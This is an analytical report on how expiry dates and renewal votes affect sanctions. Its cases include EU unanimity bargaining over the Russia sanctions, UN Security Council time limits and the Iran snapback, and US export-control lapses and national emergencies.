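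The EU has renewed its economic sanctions on Russia 23 times out of 23, even though a single government can block a renewal. If each government independently had a 99% chance of supporting a renewal, about one renewal in four would fail, and 23 successes in a row would happen about once in 500 tries. Clearly the governments don't decide independently, and they can also bargain with one another. At the UN, by contrast, one veto has ended a whole sanctions regime.

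### How the EU renews its sanctions on Russia

EU sanctions rest on decisions of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote. Most of these decisions run for six or twelve months. The restrictions on trade with Crimea, for example, run for twelve months at a time, and *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/1360* (2026) extended them to June 2027. Renewal requires unanimity, although a government that abstains doesn't block it.

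The EU's two largest sets of sanctions on Russia long had six-month terms. One set restricts economic sectors such as finance, energy and technology. The other freezes the assets of listed people and organisations and imposes travel bans on the people.

The EU's economic sanctions on Russia date from 31 July 2014. Under Article 9 of the Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP* (2014), governments are to renew or amend them "if the Council deems that its objectives have not been met". Failure to change Russia's behaviour is therefore a ground for renewal. However, the voting rule makes renewal harder, because a single government can block it for any reason.

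The first term lasted a year. Interfax-Ukraine's *European Council extends economic sanctions against Russia for 6 months* reports that in March 2015 EU leaders tied the sanctions to the Minsk agreements, a ceasefire and political settlement for eastern Ukraine due to be carried out by the end of that year. Russia had a stated condition for ending the sanctions but couldn't meet it alone, because Ukraine had obligations too. In 2021 governments were still citing the unfulfilled agreements as their reason for renewal, according to Ukrinform's *EU prolongs sanctions against Russia by six months*.

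The first renewal came in June 2015. Twenty-one more six-month renewals followed, and on 25 June 2026 the 23rd extended the sanctions by a year, to 31 July 2027.

Even that count understates how much the restrictions lasted and grew, because each renewal after 2022 continued far more than the original measure. In 2014 the limits on raising money in Europe covered five Russian banks, three oil companies and three arms manufacturers. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU adopted 20 further packages of sanctions. By 2026 the measures also covered seaborne oil, broadcasters and cryptocurrency services, according to the EU diplomatic service's statement *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (EEAS, 2026).

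Sanctions with short terms can still last a long time, though the short terms guarantee frequent bargaining. By the formula T/p, a sanction with a six-month term and about a 3% chance of ending at each expiry date lasts roughly fifteen years on average, about as long as a US antidumping duty.

### What governments got for their votes

The economic sanctions were due for renewal in January 2025. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had stalled the renewal since December, saying he wanted to wait for Donald Trump's inauguration. He gave way after the European Commission offered assurances on energy, including that it would continue talks with Ukraine about gas supplies through Ukrainian pipelines (Energy Connects, *EU Agrees to Extend Russia Sanctions as Hungary Backs Down*, 2025). These assurances were non-binding (Euronews, 2025), so Hungary had delayed renewing sanctions on most of Russia's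 trade with the EU and received very little in return.

Hungary got more concessions in March, when the list of people and organisations came up for renewal. It vetoed the proposal to renew three times in one week, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU renews sanctions on Russia after being held to ransom* (2025). Hungary relented the day before the deadline, and the EU removed four names from a list of about 2,400. European Pravda's *EU extends personal sanctions against those involved in Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025) identifies them as Russia's sports minister, two businessmen and a sister of the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov. The removals were not all pure concessions, since Euronews reports that one of the businessmen, Vladimir Rashevsky, came off the list because the legal case against him was weak.

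In September 2025 Hungary and Slovakia reportedly demanded that six more names be removed from the list. The EU renewed the list, but it was unclear at the time whether any of the six had been removed. In March 2026 the EU renewed the list again, covering about 2,600 people and organisations, and removed two living people and five who had died, according to UNN's *EU extends personal sanctions for aggression against Ukraine for another six months* (2026).

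The unanimity requirement for renewal gives the most leverage to the governments that care least about the sanctions, because they can credibly threaten to let them expire. Governments that badly want the sanctions have to accept almost any deal that keeps most of the list. The threats have therefore been much more effective at removing individual names than at ending the sanctions.

Refusing to renew sanctions also hurts the government that refuses. Hungary would have angered 26 partners whose agreement it needed on money and other EU business, which probably helps explain why it repeatedly settled for so little. Although the sanctions would legally have expired without renewal, a Russian bank would have been unwise to plan on that happening.

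### Removing the central bank's money from the cycle

The largest item at risk was about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets, which could have gone back to Russia if one renewal had failed. Most of these assets were at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and investors.

On 12 December 2025 the EU moved the freeze to a different legal basis. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) relies on Article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers measures for economic difficulties. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute on European policy, explains that this article allows a qualified majority vote. Such a vote normally requires at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation. Under the old procedure, either vote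 alone would have blocked a renewal.

The regulation's text refers to "exceptional and temporary emergency measures", but it has no six-month deadline, and the freeze can stay in place for as long as the economic risks persist, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026). The EU therefore replaced a freeze that would end unless every member state agreed to renew it with one that continues without a vote. It made the change seven weeks before the earlier freeze was due to end, so it is unknown whether that renewal would have passed.

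Whether the treaty allows this is disputed. The EU argues that Russia's war is causing serious economic difficulties in Europe and could make them worse. Releasing a huge sum to the Russian state could plausibly add to those difficulties. *From Security to Economics* (2025), published on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, counters that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy and that the EU has exceeded its powers.

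Their objection is serious because large sanctions nearly always have economic consequences for the governments that impose them. If those consequences are enough to justify Article 122, governments could avoid the unanimity rule for many other sanctions too. But €210 billion is an extreme case, and EU governments had already used the article for other large emergency schemes, including loan programmes from the euro crisis and the pandemic listed by SIEPS. The Russian central bank has asked an EU court to annul the regulation (case T‑150/26).

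### Longer terms in 2026

Hungarian voters removed Orbán from office in 2026, and EU leaders used the opportunity to make the remaining sanctions harder to block. In June they renewed the economic sanctions for twelve months instead of six for the first time, according to dpa's *EU extends Russia sanctions for the first time by twelve months* (2026).

France held up the renewal of the list of people and organisations because it wanted Usmanov removed, citing national security. Luxembourg demanded the same for the banker Mikhail Fridman, who had launched a $16 billion claim against it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *EU renews Russia sanctions* (2026). Latvia strongly opposed removing the two men. The Straits Times' *EU envoys extend Russia sanctions by seven days to debate six-month renewal* (2026) reported that, with no agreement by 14 September, EU envoys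 moved the deadline from 15 to 22 September.

On the last day, EU members reached a deal that removed Usmanov and Fridman from the list and kept roughly 3,000 others on it for three years. Latvia abstained, which let the deal pass, and said it would look into imposing its own sanctions. Belgium also abstained, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026). Latvia's prime minister said France had agreed to start talks about Latvia joining a French nuclear deterrence initiative. The reports don't establish that France agreed to this in exchange for Latvia's abstention, but the bargaining may have extended beyond sanctions.

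Ukraine's foreign minister called the removals "shameful and unjustifiable". The Irish government, then chairing the Council of the EU, said the longer term would improve the sanctions' "durability and predictability", according to The Insider's *EU extends Russia sanctions for three years* (2026).

Both had a point, because the two billionaires' release had little to do with any change in their conduct or Russia's, and the deal made the rest of the list much more secure by cutting the opportunities to block a renewal from six to one. If each renewal had a 3% chance of failing, the chance of losing the list at some point would be about 17% over six end dates, compared with 3% for a single end date in September 2029.

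The longer term also changes what a sympathetic government can do for someone on the list. Under the old schedule, it could threaten to let the whole list expire within six months. Until 2029, it generally has to persuade the other governments to agree to remove that person. Listed people can still go to court, but frequent renewals made that less useful. In April 2024 an EU court annulled Fridman's listing for the period up to March 2023, but he stayed on the list because the EU had since renewed the listing in new decisions.

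### EU sanctions that did end

The Russian sanctions are unusually important to the EU, but some other EU sanctions have ended. In 2005 the EU imposed an arms embargo and travel bans on Uzbekistan after security forces killed hundreds of people in the city of Andijan. It dropped the travel bans in 2008 and let the embargo expire in 2009, although Uzbekistan had never allowed the independent international inquiry that the EU had demanded. Germany, which used an air base in the country, had long argued for ending the sanctions. So EU sanctions can lapse even when their main demand has not been met, if governments lose interest in them.

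In February 2016 the EU let sanctions on 170 people and three companies in Belarus expire. It had suspended them four months earlier, after Belarus released its political prisoners in August 2015. The EU kept an arms embargo and its sanctions on four people suspected of involvement in disappearances. In 2020, after a disputed election and a violent crackdown, it began imposing sanctions on Belarusian officials again. Because these sanctions came more than four years later and for a different reason, they count as a new measure rather than a replacement for the expired ones.

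The end of other sanctions did not depend on an expiry date. The EU repealed its sanctions framework for the Maldives in 2019, after a change of government there, without having sanctioned anyone under it. In May 2025, a few months after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, the EU lifted its economic sanctions on Syria but kept sanctions on people linked to his government.

None of these sanctions ended because one government vetoed a renewal that all the others wanted. The end dates on the Belarus and Uzbekistan sanctions gave EU governments a convenient time to drop measures that most of them no longer wanted to defend, and may also have saved them the embarrassment of a formal repeal. The EU's record therefore resembles that of antidumping duties, where end dates mostly removed measures that no longer had defenders.

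### Why the Security Council adopted time limits

The UN Security Council has 15 members. A decision on sanctions needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Any of these five can therefore end sanctions that have an expiry date by vetoing their renewal, and can keep sanctions without one in place by vetoing a decision to lift them.

In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo on Iraq with no end date. Lifting it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in 1993. By the late 1990s, the embargo was notorious for its effects on ordinary Iraqis, and France, Russia and China wanted to ease it, but the United States and Britain could keep it in place. It lasted until May 2003, after those two countries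 had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government.

Other governments responded by pressing for time limits on new sanctions. In May 2000 the Security Council put a twelve-month arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war. They signed a peace agreement that December, and the embargo expired in May 2001. The Council also adopted a time-limited embargo on rough diamonds from Sierra Leone in 2000. It lapsed in 2003, after the civil war there had ended.

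A time limit on UN sanctions lets a permanent member of the Security Council use its veto to end them rather than to keep them. Suppose each permanent member independently has an 80% chance of wanting sanctions to continue, and ignore the other ten members. All five would agree to renew sanctions about 33% of the time, so sanctions with an end date would usually expire when they next came up for renewal. They would agree to lift sanctions only about 0.03% of the time, so sanctions without an end date would almost always continue.

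The ten elected members matter too, because a renewal needs nine positive votes and an abstention doesn't count as one. The arms embargo on South Sudan got exactly nine votes when the Council imposed it in 2018 and again when it renewed it in May 2025, so if one of the nine had abstained in 2025, the embargo would have ended without a veto.

The United States did not accept time limits on all Security Council sanctions. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, the Council replaced its time-limited sanctions on the Taliban and al-Qaida with sanctions that it would review but that would continue by default. The Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date either.

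The UN sanctions on North Korea were permanent, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was then buying North Korean weapons for use in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal. The veto shut down the panel but could not end the sanctions, because they had no expiry date. Losing the panel still weakened the sanctions, since it had been the main official source of evidence about violations.

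### The Russian veto on Mali

In September 2017 the Security Council created travel bans and asset freezes for people who obstructed Mali's 2015 peace agreement between the government and armed groups in the north. Mali's government had asked for them. The measures ran for a year at a time, and the Council eventually listed eight people.

Mali's army then took power in coups in 2020 and 2021, brought in fighters from Russia's Wagner Group and told UN peacekeepers to leave. In August 2023 Mali's foreign minister asked the Security Council to end the sanctions. That month, the panel of experts monitoring them reported that the army and its "foreign security partners", widely understood to mean Wagner, had systematically used violence against women to spread terror.

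France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing both the sanctions and the panel for a year. Thirteen members voted in favour on 30 August, but China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft. Russia's own proposal would have extended the sanctions for one last year but closed the panel at once. Only Russia voted for it, while Japan voted against and the other 13 members abstained. The sanctions expired the next day.

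Russia had been willing to continue the sanctions for another year but preferred no sanctions to sanctions with a panel, so their expiry doesn't show that anyone had found them unnecessary. Russia argued that the panel was biased, and the Malian government's request deserves some weight, since the sanctions had started at Mali's invitation. But the peace agreement the sanctions were supposed to protect was in serious trouble. Fighting between the army and the northern groups resumed that month, and the government abandoned the agreement in January 2024.

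When a permanent member vetoes the renewal of sanctions, or would veto their repeal, the outcome generally reflects that state's interest rather than a finding about whether the sanctions are still needed. A time limit shifts the deciding vote from the member that most wants the sanctions kept to the one that most wants them gone, so self-interest still affects the decision.

The UN restrictions on the eight people on the list lapsed. The EU kept its own Mali sanctions, which it had created in 2021 and aimed mainly at people obstructing a return to civilian rule.

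### Iran's dated relief

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to prevent a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, which it wanted to become permanent. The Western parties wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but they expected Russia or China to veto a new resolution.

Security Council Resolution 2231 was a compromise that ended the earlier UN sanctions but kept some restrictions, which would expire on fixed dates without a further vote. It also included a procedure, soon known as "snapback", for restoring the old sanctions.

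| Part of Resolution 2231 | End date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on arms transfers | 18 October 2020 | Lapsed at the UN; the EU kept its own arms embargo |
| Missile restrictions and UN asset freezes | 18 October 2023 | Lapsed at the UN; the EU kept equivalent measures |
| The resolution itself, including snapback | 18 October 2025 | Snapback restored the old UN sanctions three weeks earlier |

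The United States, which had left the nuclear deal in 2018, tried to stop the first expiry by proposing in August 2020 to extend the arms restrictions indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other 11 Security Council members abstained. The United States then claimed to have triggered snapback, but 13 of the 15 members rejected the claim, mostly because the United States had left the deal. The restrictions lapsed on schedule. This was about as strong a test as an end date can face, because the Council's most powerful member wanted the restrictions to continue.

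The EU had its own embargo on Iran, which was to last until October 2023 under the nuclear deal. When that date came, the EU kept the embargo and its missile-related sanctions, and added people and companies that had been on the UN's list to its own. European governments said that Iran had been breaking its nuclear commitments since 2019, and objected to its supply of drones to Russia. Iran replied that the EU was breaking the deal, and that its own breaches were a response to the American withdrawal and Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic benefits.

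The effect of the UN restrictions' expiry in October 2023 depended on the seller's country. A Russian manufacturer no longer needed the Security Council's approval to sell missile technology to Iran, but a German one was still banned from doing so under EU sanctions.

### How snapback reversed the veto

A participant in the deal could start the snapback by notifying the Security Council of significant non-performance. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, and Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

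Britain, France and Germany sent the notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a draft to continue the relief. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, so it would have failed even without the vetoes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September, and the EU restored its own related sanctions the next day.

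Iran had been within three weeks of the date when the resolution, and the snapback power with it, would have ended. The UN arms restrictions had ended just under five years earlier, and the missile restrictions less than two years earlier. The restored resolutions date from 2006 to 2010 and have no end date, so ending them again requires a new decision that the United States, Britain or France can veto.

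Russia, China and Iran rejected the snapback as legally invalid. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had not used its dispute procedure properly, and they declared that Resolution 2231 had ended on 18 October as planned. The Europeans replied that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium was far beyond the deal's limits and that they had followed the resolution. No court has settled whether the snapback was valid. Because UN sanctions rely on states to enforce them, the practical effect of the end date depends partly on which governments Iran deals with.

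Snapback made the original deal possible, because the Western states would probably not have agreed to fixed expiry dates without it. It also made those dates less reliable, since an Iranian planner in 2015 could be fairly sure that the arms restrictions would expire in 2020, but not that they would expire permanently.

### What data on sanctions terminations can show

Judging how often expiry dates matter requires more than a handful of prominent cases. The best starting point is the International Sanctions Termination dataset, built by the political scientists Hana Attia and Julia Grauvogel. It covers sanctions by the United States, the EU, the UN and regional organisations between 1990 and 2018. Most earlier research focused on when governments impose sanctions and whether sanctions work. Attia and Grauvogel recorded how sanctions end, including any partial easing beforehand, which matters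 in cases like Belarus, where governments suspended sanctions before dropping them.

The dataset also records whether sanctions came with an expiry date, a review clause or stated conditions for lifting them. It can be used to measure how common these clauses are and what happened to the sanctions that had them, but not the clauses' effect, because governments may well give end dates to the sanctions they already expect to be short. For example, the Security Council set a twelve-month limit on an embargo on two states at war and no limit on its sanctions on al-Qaida. The embargo would probably have ended sooner than the al-Qaida sanctions even without the limit.

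Comparing sanctions from different senders doesn't isolate the effect of expiry dates. The EU puts an end date on nearly all of its own sanctions, so there are few permanent ones to compare them with. If EU sanctions turn out shorter or longer than American ones, the cause could be the expiry clause, the EU's unanimity rule, or differences in whom the two target. Comparing UN sanctions before and after 2000 has a similar problem, because the Security Council also moved from embargoes on whole economies to narrower measures around then.

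A convincing estimate would require similar sanctions that differ only in whether they have an end date, and these are rare. In 2026 the EU moved its Russian listings from a six-month to a three-year term with almost the same people on them. This offers a possible test, because researchers can compare how many names come off under each schedule. But the war, the governments involved and the courts' decisions will also change by 2029, which will make it hard to attribute any difference to the schedule.

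The end of sanctions is more clearly associated with changes in leadership. In a 2004 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Fiona McGillivray and Allan Stam studied 47 sanctions cases and found that sanctions were much more likely to end after a change of leader in a non-democratic state, whether that state was imposing the sanctions or subject to them. They found no such relationship for democracies. Syria in 2025 fits this pattern. Hungary's 2026 election had a different effect, because the new government helped the other sanctioning countries lengthen the sanctions term.

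## Expiry dates in United States export control and sanctions law

US presidents can keep a restriction in force by moving it to another legal basis, as the EU did with Russia's central bank assets. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, a president who declares a national emergency over a foreign threat can block or regulate many dealings with foreigners, including exports. Presidents have used IEEPA to keep export controls in force every time the law behind them expired.

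That law, the Export Administration Act of 1979, covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It is the closest precedent for an end date on AI chip rules because advanced chips are also dual-use and the same department, Commerce, licenses their export.

### A law that expired while its controls continued

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade. Congress traditionally delegated its power over exports to the president only for limited periods, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002). The expiry dates gave members of Congress a regular chance to revise the controls, but members often failed to agree on a new law in time.

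| The Act expired | Congress revived or replaced it | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---:|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | 2 months |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 1990 | March 1993 | 2½ years |
| August 1994 | November 2000 | 6¼ years |
| August 2001 | August 2018, with a new law | 17 years |

The Act was out of force for about 27 of the 35 years between its first expiry and its replacement. Each time it expired, the president declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered the existing controls to continue. This report classes these gaps, which official documents call "lapses", as replacements because exporters still needed the same licences for the same goods. The table leaves out a gap of a few days in the summer of 1994.

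The events of 2001 show how routine this had become. Congress had revived the Act in November 2000, so President George W. Bush formally ended the previous emergency in April 2001. His final report on it appears in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2001). The revived Act was due to expire on 20 August. On 17 August Bush declared a new emergency in the executive order *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (2001), citing the Act's expiry as part of the reason. In a message to Congress, the White House (2001) pointed out that neither branch had allowed export controls to lapse since 1949.

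The next report to Congress was the *Periodic Report on the National Emergency* (2002), whose title continued "caused by the lapse of the Export Administration Act". The lapse was predictable, since Congress had itself put the expiry date into law. Bush's worry was reasonable, though, because without any controls a foreign buyer could have freely ordered equipment useful for making nuclear weapons. Congress clearly didn't want that either, and no court stopped presidents from using IEEPA to keep the controls in place.

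### What the emergency could not replace

Most exporters carried on business as before, because Bush's order kept every existing rule and licence in force except where they conflicted with two sections of IEEPA. One section protects personal communications and humanitarian donations, among other things, from presidential control, and the other sets the penalties for violations.

At first, the biggest difference was in the penalties. Under the Export Administration Act, Commerce could fine a company up to $100,000 for a violation that affected national security. Under IEEPA in 2001, the limit was about $11,000, which a large exporter could treat as a minor business expense. Congress raised the IEEPA limit to $50,000 in 2006 and to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, in 2007. The maximum fine was then higher than it had been under the expired Act.

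Commerce's enforcement agents also lost their own legal powers to make arrests and carry firearms, so they had to become special deputies of the US Marshals Service to do either.

The confidentiality of licence applications was less secure. The Act had kept them secret, partly to protect companies' commercial information. The publisher of the *St. Petersburg Times* argued that this protection had expired with the Act, and a federal trial court agreed. An appeals court reversed the decision in January 2001, soon after Congress had revived the Act. In 2003 another appeals court let Commerce withhold similar records from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group, although the Act had expired again by then. Until the courts ruled, companies did not know whether their applications would stay secret.

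People accused of illegal exports had less success when they argued that no valid law was in force any more. In 1982 a federal appeals court upheld convictions over the sale of laser mirrors to the Soviet Union in 1976. An earlier export law had expired in 1976, but the president had kept its rules in force under a wartime statute, the forerunner of IEEPA.

The gap could even leave exporters worse off, because the Act's end date took away a legal protection and left the controls in place. In 2010 Micei International, a Macedonian company, tried to challenge a Commerce penalty directly in a federal appeals court, as the Act had allowed. The court refused to hear the case because the right to go straight to an appeals court had expired with the Act, and a president can't give courts jurisdiction by executive order.

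### Why the gap lasted seventeen years

In September 1999 the Senate Banking Committee unanimously approved a new export control bill. Other senators then blocked a vote on it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The full Senate passed a later version by 85 votes to 14 on 6 September 2001, five days before the September 11 attacks. In the House, one committee attached 35 amendments to its own version and another changed it further. Fergusson (2003), in *The Export Administration Act*, partly attributes the deadlock to tension between national security and commercial interests. In November 2001 the House also passed a simple temporary extension, but the Senate did not act on it that session.

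Both sides could reject a compromise because the existing controls would continue, so supporters of looser controls did not risk losing the licensing system and supporters of tighter controls did not risk leaving dangerous technology unregulated. If the controls had really been due to end on 20 August 2001, Congress would very probably have passed at least a short extension. An expiry date gives opponents of a law more bargaining power only if something changes when the date arrives, and very little changed in August 2001.

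The expiry dates may therefore have weakened Congress, which had adopted them to keep some control over its power. During the gaps, presidents chose to follow the expired Act's provisions "to the extent permitted by law", which gave them more freedom than a binding statute would have. Congress could still have passed new restrictions, but a president who disliked them could have vetoed the bill and carried on under IEEPA.

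In August 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which has no expiry date, as part of the annual defence act. It kept existing rules and licences in force and repealed all but three sections of the 1979 Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran* (2026) explains. Those sections, which concern penalties for foreign companies involved in certain weapons-related or illegal exports, still depended on the emergency that the 1979 Act's expiry had prompted in 2001. Presidents therefore kept renewing the emergency, as Joe Biden did in August 2024.

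Controls on AI chips now rest mainly on the 2018 law. If one of these rules had an end date, Commerce could issue another after it expired without a declared emergency, because its authority to control exports is permanent.

### Emergencies that expire every year

IEEPA powers also require renewal, at least formally, because they depend on a declared emergency. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, each emergency ends after one year unless the president continues it.

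Congress passed that Act because old emergencies had never ended. *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* (Little, 2025) recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four still in force, including one from the banking crisis of 1933. Presidents had used another, declared by Harry Truman for the Korean War, to obtain powers for the Vietnam War. The new law ended all four and created two checks on future emergencies.

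A national emergency expires on its next anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register and informs Congress during the 90 days before that date. The White House's *Notice—Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), a typical example, renewed an emergency from March 1995 for the 31st time. Renewal requires no vote or inquiry, and the president both renews the emergency and uses the powers it provides.

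As the other check, the law requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether the emergency should end. Both chambers ignored this duty for more than four decades, which had no effect because an emergency continues whether or not they meet. Neither voted on ending one until 2019.

By then it was also much harder for Congress to end an emergency. The 1976 law had let the two chambers do so by simple majorities, without the president's agreement. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress can't use this kind of "legislative veto". Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls that majority "effectively insurmountable".

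Congress first voted to end a national emergency in 2019, when both chambers passed a resolution against the one President Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution. He had already planned to end that emergency a month later.

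### How long emergencies last

Around 40 emergencies were in force when Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to Little, and the number has since risen to about 50. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts it at 48. Presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the Act by mid-2025, so a little under half of those had ended.

The oldest national emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government property after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) records the emergency's 46th renewal in November 2025.

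Bill Clinton's emergencies better show the usual pattern. He declared 17, and five were still in force in January 2025, about 28 years later on average. One would expect about that many to survive if each had a little over a 4% chance of ending at each anniversary. An emergency's expected life would then be about 23 years by the formula T/p, longer than the 15 years calculated earlier for a US antidumping duty, although the duty's term is five times as long.

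This is a rough estimate, since the chance surely varies between emergencies. It also counts an emergency as ended even if another replaced it. One of Clinton's twelve ended emergencies covered export controls. It ended when Congress revived the Export Administration Act, and four months later Bush declared a new one.

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a research and advocacy institute in New York, told Little that the 1979 emergency continues because the government imposed sanctions under it and still wants them. The same reason explains most of the other long-lived emergencies. A president who lets an emergency expire loses the legal basis for the sanctions that depend on it, while renewing it takes one signature and attracts almost no attention. A president can also use an old emergency to support later sanctions. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in August 2018, he relied on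 the emergency Clinton declared in 1995.

A crisis from 1979 is no longer an emergency in any ordinary sense, as critics say, but the sanctions may still be useful. Congress could authorise them directly, which would be more honest about their purpose. It could also change the system, because presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not from the Constitution (Goitein, 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). But a president would probably veto a serious limit. Even the best-known reform bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act of 2019, exempted emergencies that a president declares only to use IEEPA. It would have ended other emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them.

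### Four sanctions laws with end dates

Congress has also put expiry dates on some laws that impose sanctions or require the president to do so. The table shows what happened to four of them.

| Law | First end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Burma import ban, 2003 | 2004, then yearly | Congress renewed it nine times; most of it lapsed in July 2013 |
| Iran Sanctions Act, 1996 | August 2001 | Congress has extended it every time, most recently to the end of 2031 |
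| Global Magnitsky Act, 2016 | December 2022 | Congress removed the end date in April 2022 |
| Caesar Act on Syria, 2019 | December 2024 | Congress extended it to 2029, then repealed it in December 2025 |

The Burma ban is the only one of the four that ended by expiring. Congress had banned imports from Burma because of the military government's repression, and had to renew the ban each year. By 2012 the generals had allowed some political reforms, and the Obama administration waived most of the ban that November. Congress let the ban expire in July 2013.

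The 2013 lapse was also incomplete. Within about ten days, Obama used IEEPA to keep the ban on Burmese jade and rubies, a trade that enriched the army. That ban remained until October 2016, when he ended the national emergency that authorized it. Ruby dealers therefore waited three years longer for relief than clothing factories in Yangon, and in both cases the restriction ended when the president wanted it to.

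The Caesar Act was meant to punish foreigners who did business with the government of Bashar al-Assad. It was due to expire in December 2024, less than two weeks after rebels overthrew him and removed the main reason for the sanctions. Congress still extended it for five years in the annual defence act, because negotiators had settled the text, including the extension, just before Assad fled.

Trump began easing the sanctions by waiver in 2025, but the waivers were temporary, and Syrian officials and potential investors wanted a full repeal. A six-month waiver is of little use to a company that expects to spend ten years rebuilding a power station. Congress included the repeal in the next defence act, which the president signed on 18 December 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). An ordinary repeal therefore ended the law, about a year after its original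 end date and four years before the new one.

The Global Magnitsky Act lets the president freeze the assets of foreigners involved in serious human rights abuses or corruption and bar them from the United States. Congress made the Act permanent eight months before it was due to expire. The sanctions would probably have continued anyway, because since December 2017 presidents had imposed them under an executive order that also relied on IEEPA and covered a wider range of conduct than the Act.

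### The Iran Sanctions Act in 2026

The Iran Sanctions Act was due to expire on 31 December 2026. It requires the president to impose sanctions on people who invest in Iran's petroleum industry or supply it with refined petroleum products, though the president can waive many of these sanctions. Congress passed the act in 1996 with a five-year term and later extended it to 2006, 2011, 2016 and 2026.

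The 2016 extension passed the House by 419 votes to 1 and the Senate by 99 to 0, according to Steptoe's *Iran Sanctions Extension Act Becomes Law Without President Obama's Signature*. By then the United States had lifted many of its sanctions on Iran under the nuclear deal. Obama let the extension become law without signing it. His administration considered it unnecessary, arguing that the president could restore the same sanctions under IEEPA even if the Act expired, according to PAAIA, an Iranian American organisation.

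In mid-June 2026, after months of fighting and a ceasefire, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that promised to eventually end all US sanctions as part of a final deal. The Iran Sanctions Act was next due to expire about six months later, so Congress could have helped to deliver part of that promise by not renewing it. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports strong sanctions, warned that letting the Act expire would signal that the government did not intend to enforce sanctions.

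The agreement soon broke down. On 22 June the Treasury had licensed sales of Iranian oil until 21 August, but it revoked the licence on 7 July, more than six weeks early, after Iran resumed firing on ships. Trump said the next day that the memorandum was "over". The end date on this relief was no more reliable than the end dates on many restrictions.

Trump then urged the Senate to add a five-year extension of the Iran Sanctions Act to a bill on Russia, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate rolls Iran sanctions extension into Russia sanctions bill* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget said in its 28 July *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) that the extension would preserve "critical authorities" for the president. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said everybody was probably fine with the addition because "we would do it anyway", as E&E News reported in *Senate adding Iran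 sanctions to Russia bill*.

The House passed the bill by 262 votes to 159 on 16 September, according to ABC News' *House passes Russia and Iran sanctions bill championed by Sen. Lindsey Graham* (2026). Much of the Democratic criticism concerned new powers to put tariffs on buyers of Russian oil, so the much larger vote against the bill than in 2016 is weak evidence about support for the Iran sanctions. Ruthven (2026) reported in *Trump signs Lindsey Graham Russia-Iran sanctions bill into law* that Trump signed it two days later. The Act will now expire at the end of 2031 unless Congress extends it again, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Senate Passes Graham Sanctions Act, Shifting Russia Pressure from Policy to Statute*.

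The U.S. House of Representatives had earlier passed a separate bill to remove the end date. The compromise kept it, so Iran will have another formal deadline. Iran has little reason to give that deadline much weight, because Congress has extended the Act both when relations were improving and when they were at their worst, and under presidents of both parties.

### What a second legal basis changes

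Maia Nikoladze of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, called the Iran extension largely symbolic, according to ComplexDiscovery. She has a good case, because sanctions on the same conduct would have remained available under executive orders if the Act had expired, as Global Sanctions' *US Congress research service updates Iran sanctions report* (2026) explains. But the Act requires sanctions that the executive orders only permit, so its expiry would have removed one obstacle for a president who wanted to ease pressure on Iran.

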